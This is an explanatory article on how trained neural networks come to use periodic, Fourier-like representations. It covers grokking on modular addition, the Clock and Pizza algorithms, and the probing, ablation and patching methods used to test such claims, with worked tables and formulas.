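# Periodic and Fourier-like representations found inside trained neural networks

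## Waves, periods and how to find them in a network

A trained neural network has a periodic, or Fourier-like, representation when its internal values vary as sine and cosine waves of the input. These representations appear in networks that do arithmetic, predict text, classify images or track location, even though nobody designed the networks to use them. The simplest example is a network that has learned to add.

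Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do at 12. On a clock, 8 hours after 7 is 3, or (7 + 8) mod 12 = 3. They used p = 97 and presented each of the 97 numbers as an arbitrary symbol "with no internal structure", so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, or even that the symbols stood for numbers. The network received part of the addition table and had to fill in the rest. When Power and colleagues mapped the output weights of a trained network, the numbers lay around a ring, and a line joining each number to the one 8 higher ran along the ring.

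In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues found a similar pattern in the vectors their network used to represent the input numbers. Their plots from several stages of training show that the vectors started out random and became orderly just as the network began to get unseen sums right. In a simpler version, with p = 11 and only two values per vector, the points formed a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports periodic features in an image-generating model that received a picture, rather than a symbol, for each number.

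This raises two questions that recur in every later case. Does the network use its waves to compute, or does it merely contain them? And could anyone have predicted the waves before looking?

### The parts of a network

A neural network does simple arithmetic in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The weights are the multipliers in that arithmetic, and training sets them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer, the design behind today's language models. It had one main block, which made it small enough to analyze in detail, and was trained on addition mod 113.

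The network's input consists of tokens, the units a language model processes, with one token per number. The network looks up each token's embedding, a list of 128 values that represents the token. An attention layer then combines information from the two numbers. The next layer has 512 neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. Finally, the network produces 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities.

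The training loss measures how little probability the network gave to the correct answers in its training examples, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Many training runs add weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the pull. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data their networks needed, compared with most other changes they tried, and that the ring was easier to see in networks trained with it. Nanda and colleagues' networks never learned to generalise without weight decay or a similar restraint.

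### The discrete Fourier transform

"The embedding contains a wave" is a claim about a list of values, and the standard tool for checking it is the discrete Fourier transform. The transform rewrites any list as a sum of sine and cosine waves and gives the strength and phase of each, the phase being the point in its cycle at which a wave starts. Take a list of N values, $x_0$ to $x_{N-1}$. The wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the whole list, so its period, the number of steps in one cycle, is N/k. To measure how much of that wave the list contains, multiply each value by the height of the wave at the same place and add up the products, once for the cosine and once for the sine:

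$$A_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{N},\qquad B_k=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\sin\frac{2\pi kn}{N}$$

The strength is $\sqrt{A_k^2+B_k^2}$, and the relative sizes and signs of $A_k$ and $B_k$ determine the phase. Most papers combine the two sums into one complex number, $X_k=\sum_n x_n e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$, which equals $A_k-iB_k$.

Eight values are enough to see it work. Let the list alternate between 5 and 1, and test it against the cosines of frequency 4 (period 2) and frequency 2 (period 4):

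| Place n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Cosine, frequency 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Product | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 | 16 |
| Cosine, frequency 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| Product | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

At frequency 4 the wave is high wherever the list is high, and the products add up to 16. At frequencies 1, 2 and 3 the products cancel for both the cosine and the sine. Frequencies 5, 6 and 7 have the same strengths as 3, 2 and 1, as they do for any list of eight real numbers. At frequency 0 the result is the sum of the list, 24. Dividing 24 and 16 by eight shows that the list is a constant 3 plus a wave that alternates between +2 and −2.

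Starting the list with 1 instead of 5 changes the sum at frequency 4 to −16, which has the same strength but the opposite phase. A single repeating pattern can also produce several peaks. For example, the list 5, 1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 1 repeats every four steps but has peaks at both period 4 and period 2, because one smooth wave cannot make such a sharp pattern.

In a network, the lists to transform come from the embeddings. The mod-113 network's 113 embeddings, stacked in numerical order, form a table with 128 columns, each a list of 113 values. Taking the Fourier transform of every column and adding up the squared strengths at each frequency gives the power at that frequency. Nanda and colleagues found nearly all the power at six of the 56 frequencies, whereas a table of random values would spread it about evenly. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply this method to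 the numbers 0 to 999 in language models, and count any visible peak relative to the neighbouring frequencies as a spike.

### From a wave to a circle

A cosine by itself cannot tell all the numbers apart. On a clock face it measures how far to the top or bottom the hand points, so 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock both get zero. The sine separates them. Take the two together as the coordinates of a point,

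$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{p},\ \sin\frac{2\pi kn}{p}\right),$$

and the number n lands on a circle, at k/p of a full turn times n. With p = 12 and frequency 1, each step is 30 degrees and the result is an ordinary clock. With frequency 5 each step is 150 degrees. The twelve numbers still occupy twelve separate places, but the order around the rim is now 0, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on. With frequency 4 they fall on only three places, and 0, 3, 6 and 9 share one of them. That kind of collision needs a common factor between k and p, so it cannot happen when p is prime, as 97 and 113 are.

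This would explain the odd ordering in Power and colleagues' ring. With p = 97, a wave of frequency 12 places each number 12/97 of a turn past the previous one. Eight steps add up to 96/97 of a turn, one place short of a full circle, so numbers that differ by 8 end up next to each other.

A strong frequency in the embeddings usually means that the numbers lie on a circle, but this requires the cosine and sine parts to lie along different directions of the embedding. If both lie along the same direction, the numbers run back and forth on a line. The wave of period 2 has no sine part, so it places all even numbers at one point and all odd numbers at another.

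When numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, adding 3 to each one rotates them all by the same angle. Such rotations form a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in succession is equivalent to doing one operation in the set, and each operation can be undone by one in the set. On a clock, for example, turning the hand by 7 hours and then by 8 has the same effect as turning it by 3, and a further turn of 5 undoes a turn of 7. Addition mod p is the group of rotations by multiples of 1/p of a full turn. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Harmonics of Learning* that the ordinary Fourier transform is the one for this group, and that every finite group has its own. If the order of a group's operations matters, its transform uses matrices, called irreducible representations, instead of waves.

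A flat spectrum is weak evidence that a network has no waves, because using the wrong transform can hide them. Networks that learn multiplication mod p seemed for some time to need nearly every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the crowded spectrum to the order in which the numbers are listed. Multiplication mod 7, for example, becomes simple if the numbers are in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, where each is 3 times the last, mod 7. Multiplying by 3 then moves one step along the list, and multiplying by 2 moves two steps. With the numbers in this kind of order, the spectrum shrinks to a few frequencies.

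### What each kind of evidence can establish

A peak in the spectrum means that some of the network's values repeat with a given period as the input number grows. Later parts of the network may not depend on those values. The embeddings of the mod-113 network contained six frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. A peak also does not guarantee that the numbers fall into cleanly separated classes. Fu and colleagues prove that a peak at period 10 is necessary but not sufficient for reading off a number's last digit by the simple method described next.

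That method is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal vectors. To look for last digits, a researcher fits ten weighted sums of a vector's entries, one per digit, and takes the largest as the prediction. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the digit in a form that takes very little computation to extract. The researcher has to test the probe on numbers left out of the fitting, because an embedding can have more entries than there are numbers to classify, and a probe can then fit almost any labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, describes a further safeguard, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does.

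Even a probe that passes both checks shows only a correlation. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a language model may hold grammatical information without using it in its predictions. Barez and colleagues mention values left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that probes rely on with the effects of changing those features directly, and concludes that many of them can be used to read out information but do not drive the model's behaviour.

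Researchers can use ablation to test whether a network uses these waves. They remove part of its internal state, by setting it to zero or to its average, and check whether the output gets worse. When Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies from a network, its performance fell to chance, but removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. Few networks give such a clear result. Barez and colleagues estimate that an identified mechanism typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour.

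Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. For example, a researcher might run an addition network on 3 and 4, save the circle coordinates of the 3, and then run the network on 5 and 4 with those coordinates in place of the 5's. If the answer changes from 9 to 7, the network was using that circle to represent the first number. The experiment isolates one difference because everything else stays the same, whereas an ablation can worsen performance simply by putting the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

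Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. Copying a part from a run that works into a run that fails tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the right answer, while copying from the failing run into the working one tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ when a network has redundant parts. If two parts carry the same information and either is enough, spoiling one of them changes nothing, which can make it look unused. Some networks also have backup components that become active when the usual ones fail; in one set of experiments they compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that extreme cases exist in which patching any single component of a system flips the answer but ablating any single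 component does not. Damage from an ablation is therefore informative if it is specific to the task, but a lack of damage is only weak evidence that the component is unused.

Positive results from interventions also have limits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) borrows a ladder of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which places interventions above correlations. An intervention supports the claim that changing part of a network changes the output on the inputs tested. It doesn't show that the part is the only mechanism, or that it works the same way on other inputs. The concern about other inputs almost disappears for addition mod 113, because a researcher can check all 12,769 possible input pairs, but it remains for language models.

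### Waves by design and waves by training

Some networks contain sine waves because engineers put them there. A transformer's attention layer has no built-in sense of word order, so Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need*, added a fixed vector to each token's embedding to mark its position in the text:

$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)}=\sin\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}},\qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)}=\cos\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/d}}$$

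Here d is the length of the vector, 512 in their standard model, which makes 256 sine and cosine pairs. The periods run from about 6 positions to nearly 63,000. They chose these waves because moving a fixed number of places along the text turns each pair by a fixed angle, the same property that makes the clock work. They hoped this would make it easy for the network to learn to look a given distance back. They also tried learned position vectors, and the results were nearly identical. A later scheme, rotary encoding, takes the vectors that attention compares and rotates them by an angle proportional to position, instead of adding a vector. In both schemes the frequencies follow from a formula, as *Beyond Sinusoids* (2026) sets out.

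A Fourier analysis of such a code would find the waves already in its formula. In contrast, Nanda and colleagues' mod-113 network learned its position vectors, and its neurons only add, multiply and cut off at zero. Its construction included no sines or cosines, so the waves in its embeddings came from training.

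## Modular addition in a small transformer: adding by rotation

Power and colleagues studied how networks generalise from small tables of examples. In one run, they trained a small transformer on half of the table for division mod 97. It got nearly all of those examples right within 1,000 training steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000. They called this pattern grokking, in which a network first fits its training examples, apparently by memorising them, and only much later starts to get unseen examples right.

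The length of the delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. On a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues trained networks on 25 to 30 per cent of the table. In that range, removing another 1 per cent of the data lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, the delay mostly disappeared. The networks failed on a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y mod 97, even with 95 per cent of the table.

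The ring in Power and colleagues' output weights was a clue to what such a network had learned, but it didn't show how the network added two numbers. Nanda and colleagues worked that out for addition mod 113. They trained their transformer on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800 sums, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training set). The network soon got every training sum right, and after around 10,000 epochs it got nearly all the others right too.

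### The Clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues named the network's method Fourier multiplication, and later papers usually call it the Clock algorithm. It uses a few frequencies at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in their main network). At frequency $k$, adding 1 to a number rotates its point on the circle by the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which is 17 mod 113. At frequency 14, each step is a rotation of 44.6 degrees. Fifty steps make six full turns plus 70.1 degrees, and eighty steps make nine full turns plus 328.1 degrees. Adding the two leftover angles and dropping a full turn gives 38.2 degrees, which is the angle for 17. Reducing mod 113 needs no separate operation because 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns, so 130 and 17 have the same angle.

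The network has no angles to add, however. Its embeddings supply the coordinates of the two points, (0.34, 0.94) for 50 and (0.85, −0.53) for 80, where the first entry is the cosine and the second the sine. To get the coordinates of the summed angle it has to multiply, following the angle-sum identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\,\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\,\sin w_kb$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\,\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\,\sin w_kb$$

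In the example the cosine comes to 0.29 + 0.50 = 0.79 and the sine to 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62. Those are the coordinates of the point at 38.2 degrees.

What remains is to turn this point into a score for each of the 113 possible answers c. A third identity does it, with θ standing for the point's angle, $w_k(a+b)$:

$$\cos(\theta-w_kc)=\cos w_kc\,\cos\theta+\sin w_kc\,\sin\theta$$

The left side is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller for every other c. In the example, 17 gets a score of 1 and 18 gets 0.71. A network can compute this easily because $\cos w_kc$ and $\sin w_kc$ are fixed for each c and can be stored as output weights. The network does the same at every key frequency, so each logit is a weighted sum of the waves $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$.

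### Why one frequency is not enough

A single frequency would in principle pick out the right answer every time, but by a tiny margin. The 113 numbers lie 3.2 degrees apart on the circle, so the correct answer always has a wrong one next to it on each side. At frequency 14, these are the answers that are 8 too high and 8 too low, since 8 × 14 = 112, one step short of a full circle. Each scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, while the correct answer scores 1, a margin of about 0.0015. Changing the frequency changes which wrong answers are closest, but not the margin.

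Adding several frequencies works because a rival at one frequency is usually far away at another. The table gives the score of some wrong answers at each of the network's five frequencies, supposing all five waves are equally strong:

| Answer wrong by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
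| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.590 |

An answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the correct answer at frequency 14, but about as low as possible at frequency 35. Overall, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16, and it scores 2.41 below the correct answer.

The margin matters because the network's output probabilities depend on the differences between logits. A lead of 10 makes the right answer about 22,000 times as probable as its rival. To get that lead, the network would have to scale a single wave up about 6,500 times, but with five waves it only has to scale each by about 4. Larger scaling requires larger weights, so weight decay discourages using a single wave.

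### Evidence that the network works this way

The identities need products of a value that depends on a and a value that depends on b, but most of a network's arithmetic multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. The attention layer is one place where such products can arise. Each of its four parallel units, called heads, takes a share of each number token by multiplying the token's content by a factor, and both the factor and the content vary with the input. Nanda and colleagues found that in one head the shares and the content were both waves of frequency 35, and in another both were waves of frequency 52, so the output of those heads contained the required products. The other two heads mainly strengthened all five waves. That leaves the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 to the layer of 512 neurons. For 433 of those neurons, a formula with squares and products of sines and cosines at a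 single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variation in output.

The output weights are even more regular. Nanda and colleagues combined the weights from the neurons to the 113 logits into one table, which shows how each neuron's influence varies with c. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine at each key frequency, reproduced the table with an error of under 0.55 per cent. If the network runs the Clock algorithm, the neuron outputs that feed the cosine pattern at frequency k should add up to $\cos w_k(a+b)$, and those that feed the sine pattern to $\sin w_k(a+b)$. They did, and the fit explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. At frequency 41, for example, the fitted sum was 44.8 times the product of the two cosines minus 44.8 times the product of the two sines, which is the first identity multiplied by 44.8.

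This evidence is correlational, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' output that the output weights map to waves halved the test loss. Deleting only those ten directions raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. Replacing the 433 well-fitted neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3 per cent and changed no answers.

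The most persuasive of these results is that the network performed better when reduced to its wave components, because removing anything important that the account had missed should have made it perform worse. The account is still an approximation. Seventy-nine neurons did not fit the single-frequency formula well. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) measured how the neuron layer transforms the plane of each key frequency and reports that the layer distorts angles and in places flips the plane over, neither of which a pure rotation would do.

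Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned the same method with other frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the starting weights. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of data, and concluded that every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. Some networks fitted the description less closely. One relied on just two frequencies, and the predicted waves explained only 64 per cent of the variance in its logits. Some transformers average the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The next section compares this method, called the Pizza algorithm, with the Clock.

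### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the finished mechanism, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to check how much of it was already present in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies and discarded the rest of the logits, which shows how well the network would do with the Clock algorithm alone. For the excluded loss, they deleted the key frequencies and measured performance on the training examples. This deletion should raise the loss sharply if the network gets its training answers from the waves, but only slightly if it has memorised the sums, because a memorised table should be spread over all frequencies.

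During the first 1,400 epochs the training loss and the excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting its examples without the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000 epochs the training and test losses were both flat, but the excluded loss rose, which means that the network's answers to the training examples increasingly depended on the key frequencies. The restricted loss also began to fall, and the weights shrank. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the test loss suddenly dropped and the weights shrank much faster.

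By this account, test accuracy jumps suddenly because training removes the memorised material. The Clock algorithm was already in place before the jump, but the memorised material interfered with it on unseen sums. Deleting everything except the key frequencies partway through training made the network more accurate, as expected if the rest was noise. Weight decay gradually removes the memorised part because the waves alone can fit the training examples with smaller weights. Later theories describe this as a competition between two circuits.

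Grokking occurs only in a fairly narrow range of conditions. Networks trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the mod-113 table grokked. Those trained on 60 per cent or more generalised straight away, and those trained on 10 or 20 per cent had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Training on 30 per cent of the mod-401 table, about 48,000 sums, produced no delay. The networks that generalised straight away on the mod-113 table also used the Clock algorithm. The waves therefore do not depend on the delay, although researchers found both in the same experiments.

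The two measures are also of little use for predicting the jump, because computing them requires the key frequencies, which researchers get from the finished network. Barez and colleagues describe this as typical of progress measures, which researchers derive at the end of training and then apply to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues point out that one could track all 56 frequencies and take the one whose removal hurts performance most, but that still requires knowing that the network will use waves. They also had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

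### A solution written by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that add mod p without any training. The network is simpler than a transformer, with no attention and one layer of neurons, each of which squares its input. Neuron k receives one wave for each number, with phases φ and ψ that Gromov chose at random:

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}a+\varphi_k\right)+\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}b+\psi_k\right)$$

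Squaring makes the multiplication possible because the square of x + y contains the term 2xy. Twice the product of two cosines equals the cosine of the sum of their angles plus the cosine of the difference. The neuron's output therefore includes a wave in a + b, with phase φ + ψ. It also includes a constant and waves in 2a, 2b and a − b, none of which helps.

To get rid of the unwanted terms, Gromov gave the connection from neuron k to answer c the weight

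$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}c+\varphi_k+\psi_k\right)$$

Multiplying this by the wave in a + b produces, among other terms, a wave in a + b − c whose phase is zero, because φ + ψ cancels. Every neuron contributes such a wave, and all of these waves peak at the correct answer. The other terms each keep a random phase, so they nearly cancel when summed over many neurons. The cancellation improves as the number of neurons grows, and the network can be made as accurate as one likes.

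Gromov then trained networks of this kind and found nearly the same weights. Their neurons had periodic weights, and the output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases, as the formula requires. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases so that unwanted terms cancel better than they do with random phases. If the neurons cut off at zero, like those in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, instead of squaring their input, the formula still works but needs more of them. It also covers some other tasks, such as a² + b² mod p, if a and b are replaced by their squares inside the waves. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended the approach to sums of many terms, and a network trained to add four numbers mod 11 again learned similar periodic weights.

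Nanda and colleagues' networks needed some restraint to grok, either weight decay or an alternative such as randomly switching off neurons during training. Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, without weight decay or any other restraint on the weights. Power and colleagues' division run had no weight decay either. Nanda and colleagues suspected that sudden instabilities during training can act as a hidden restraint in such cases, but Gromov did not see the large growth in weights that goes with them. Gromov's result means that such restraints can't be the general explanation of grokking, or of the waves. Gromov suggested that at some point the only way left to lower the training loss is to learn the right features.

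The formula uses every available frequency, while the transformer used five of 56. The formula therefore proves that waves can perform modular addition, but it doesn't explain why a trained network would use so few frequencies.

### How far the finding repeats

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and carries a summary of what it has read from each step to the next. It has no attention layer, so it could easily have learned to add differently. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on the same task, with 30 per cent of the mod-113 table and a summary of 256 values. Six frequencies dominated its embeddings, summaries and output weights. The summary after the last token contained waves in a + b at all six, with fitting errors of less than 2 per cent. These fits do not show how the neurons produce the waves.

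The output weights could be cut down to twelve independent patterns, a pair for each frequency, without losing any accuracy. That made it possible to remove frequencies one after another:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| all six | 0.885% (chance) |

Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. This is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that every key frequency mattered, because they measured loss. Removing a frequency can shrink the right answer's lead over the wrong ones, which raises the loss, even when the right answer still scores highest.

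Networks that differ more from the transformer give similar results. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* describes an image-generating model in which waves in each separate number fade partway through the network and products of waves from both numbers replace them, as the angle-sum identities require. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* reports that continuous-time recurrent networks came to encode information in the relative timing of their oscillations, although nothing in their design favoured oscillation. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani applied the finding to training in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, adding a penalty that pushes the embeddings and output weights towards a few frequencies. Their models skipped the grokking delay and trained up to three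 times faster.

All these networks do only modular arithmetic, which is part of the reason Nanda later played the work down. In a review posted under his *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), the write-up that preceded the paper, he said he was proud of it but thought people "often overrate it". He considered his techniques specific to modular addition and not much use on real models. He also thought people underestimated how much harder it is to reverse-engineer even a one-layer language model, and read too much into grokking, which he considered a fragile state that needs just the right settings. He thought the work was mainly valuable as proof that someone can reverse-engineer a trained network in detail.

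In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied modular addition as part of a larger task. Their two-layer transformer processed sequences that first assigned numbers to letters and then gave a sum to compute mod 59, with letters, numbers or both. If the sequence set b to 17, for instance, the answer to b + 19 was 36. They kept about 30 per cent of the number pairs out of training in every form, and never put the letters a and b first in a training sum. The trained network got 99.4 per cent of the withheld pairs right, and 99.6 per cent of the sums with letters in new positions.

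The attention layers looked up the number assigned to each letter and passed it to the neuron layer, which received almost the same input for 3 + 4 as for two letters that stood for 3 and 4. When Exoo and colleagues bypassed the lookup and fed pairs of numbers into the addition part, it gave the right answer for 99.94 per cent of all 3,481 pairs. The network used one addition mechanism for every kind of question. It learned to add during roughly the first 5,000 training steps, and then learned to look up letters within about 100 steps. Sums with b in second place stayed wrong until around step 15,000, because the attention layers did not yet find the number assigned to b.

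The evidence that this mechanism adds with waves is weaker than for the mod-113 network. Exoo and colleagues show one neuron whose input closely matches Gromov's pair of cosines, at frequency 11, and they analyze the internals of only one training run. They did not test whether removing frequencies made the answers wrong. Their experiments firmly establish that the addition part is separate and reusable, but the claim that it uses waves rests mostly on its resemblance to the earlier networks.

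## Clock, Pizza and the question of whether networks share one algorithm

Two networks can place numbers on the same kind of circle and still add them differently, so resemblance to an earlier network is weak evidence of how a new one adds. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* with two small transformers that learned addition mod 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention weights, so that attention could only add the two embeddings. Both networks had circles in their embeddings and got every sum right. But the Clock algorithm needs products of the two numbers' coordinates, and the fixed-attention network lacked one of the places where such products can arise.

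### Adding by averaging

Zhong and colleagues named the fixed-attention network's method the Pizza algorithm because it works with points inside the circle instead of on the rim. It starts from the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint between 0 and 4, though closer to the centre. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 mod 12, and their midpoints lie on the line through the centre from 2 to 8. Every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, which amounts to choosing a pair of opposite pizza slices.

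In general, with $w=2\pi k/p$ as the angle of one step, the midpoint is

$$\tfrac12\big[(\cos wa,\sin wa)+(\cos wb,\sin wb)\big]=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The bracket on the right is a point on the rim at half the angle of a + b. The factor in front depends only on a − b, and its size is the midpoint's distance from the centre.

Half the angle is ambiguous: 4 and 16 are the same answer mod 12, but their halves are 2 and 8. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because the two ends of a line are 180 degrees apart and twice that is a full turn. A network can double an angle t approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than 0.17 away from cos 2t. Two neurons that cut off at zero are enough to make an absolute value, one passing on x when it is positive and the other −x. The score for each possible answer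 c is then

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the length of the midpoint, and that extra factor is the method's weakness. On the clock face, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both midpoints fall exactly on the centre, so nothing distinguishes them. With an odd p no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come very close. Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. The table gives the extra factor at each one, and the correct answer's total score if all three circles are equally strong:

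| a − b | k = 3 | k = 17 | k = 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

Numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite at frequency 3 but close together at frequency 17. In the worst case, a difference of 26, the correct answer still gets 30 per cent of the maximum score.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed this dependence by deleting everything in the embeddings except chosen circles. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for some values of a − b. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right. The ordinary network got 100 per cent right with three circles, and with one circle its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

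The fixed-attention network also had three extra circles at twice the main frequencies. The main circles fail for pairs of numbers on opposite sides, but doubling the frequency puts those numbers at the same point, where the extra circles are strongest. Removing the extra circles from the trained network lowered its accuracy only to 99.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that such circles help early in training and that weight decay later shrinks their influence.

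### Telling the two methods apart

One of Zhong and colleagues' two tests uses gradients, which measure how much a logit changes when an embedding changes slightly. If a network only adds the embeddings of a and b, the same small change to either one has the same effect. The Clock multiplies each coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, so the effects generally differ. The average similarity of the two gradients was 99 per cent in the fixed-attention network and 33 per cent in the ordinary one (100 per cent means the same direction).

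The other test measures how much the correct answer's logit varies. In the Pizza algorithm this logit depends on a − b, so it should vary little among pairs with the same difference. Zhong and colleagues divide that variation by the variation over all pairs to get a number between 0 and 1, which they call distance irrelevance. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they isolated a single circle in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula also fitted its logits better, explaining about 99 per cent of the variation, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

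Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks switched sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to switch. The researchers attribute this to extra width making the other layers more capable, while each attention head still contributes only a single factor per token. This suggests that a wide enough network might use the Pizza algorithm even with fully ordinary attention. After several tries at a width of 1,024, eight times their default, they got one that passed both tests for Pizza. An ordinary network also showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training, which later faded.

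These results apply only to networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Zhong and colleagues required the four main directions of the embeddings to be almost pure waves. Only 34 per cent of their successful one-layer networks met that standard, as did 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the study of how those networks work for later.

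### How the neurons double the angle

The formula with two absolute values is a simplification. In one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, 44 neurons read a single circle, each in its own direction. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) works out what such a group computes. The paper's main network had fixed attention, 512 neurons and p = 59, and used frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

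Almost every neuron responded mainly to one frequency, and its output weights were a wave of the same frequency. Its input phase φ determines which direction of the midpoint excites it most. The output phase was almost exactly 2φ, and the phases at each frequency were spread roughly evenly around the circle. If there were a neuron at every possible phase, adding up their outputs would be the same as computing an integral, which has an exact value:

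$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\frac23\cos w(a+b-c)$$

ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. Turning the midpoint by 10 degrees therefore activates a different set of neurons, with input phases 10 degrees further round. Their output phases are 20 degrees further round, so the layer doubles the angle, turning the combined output by 20 degrees.

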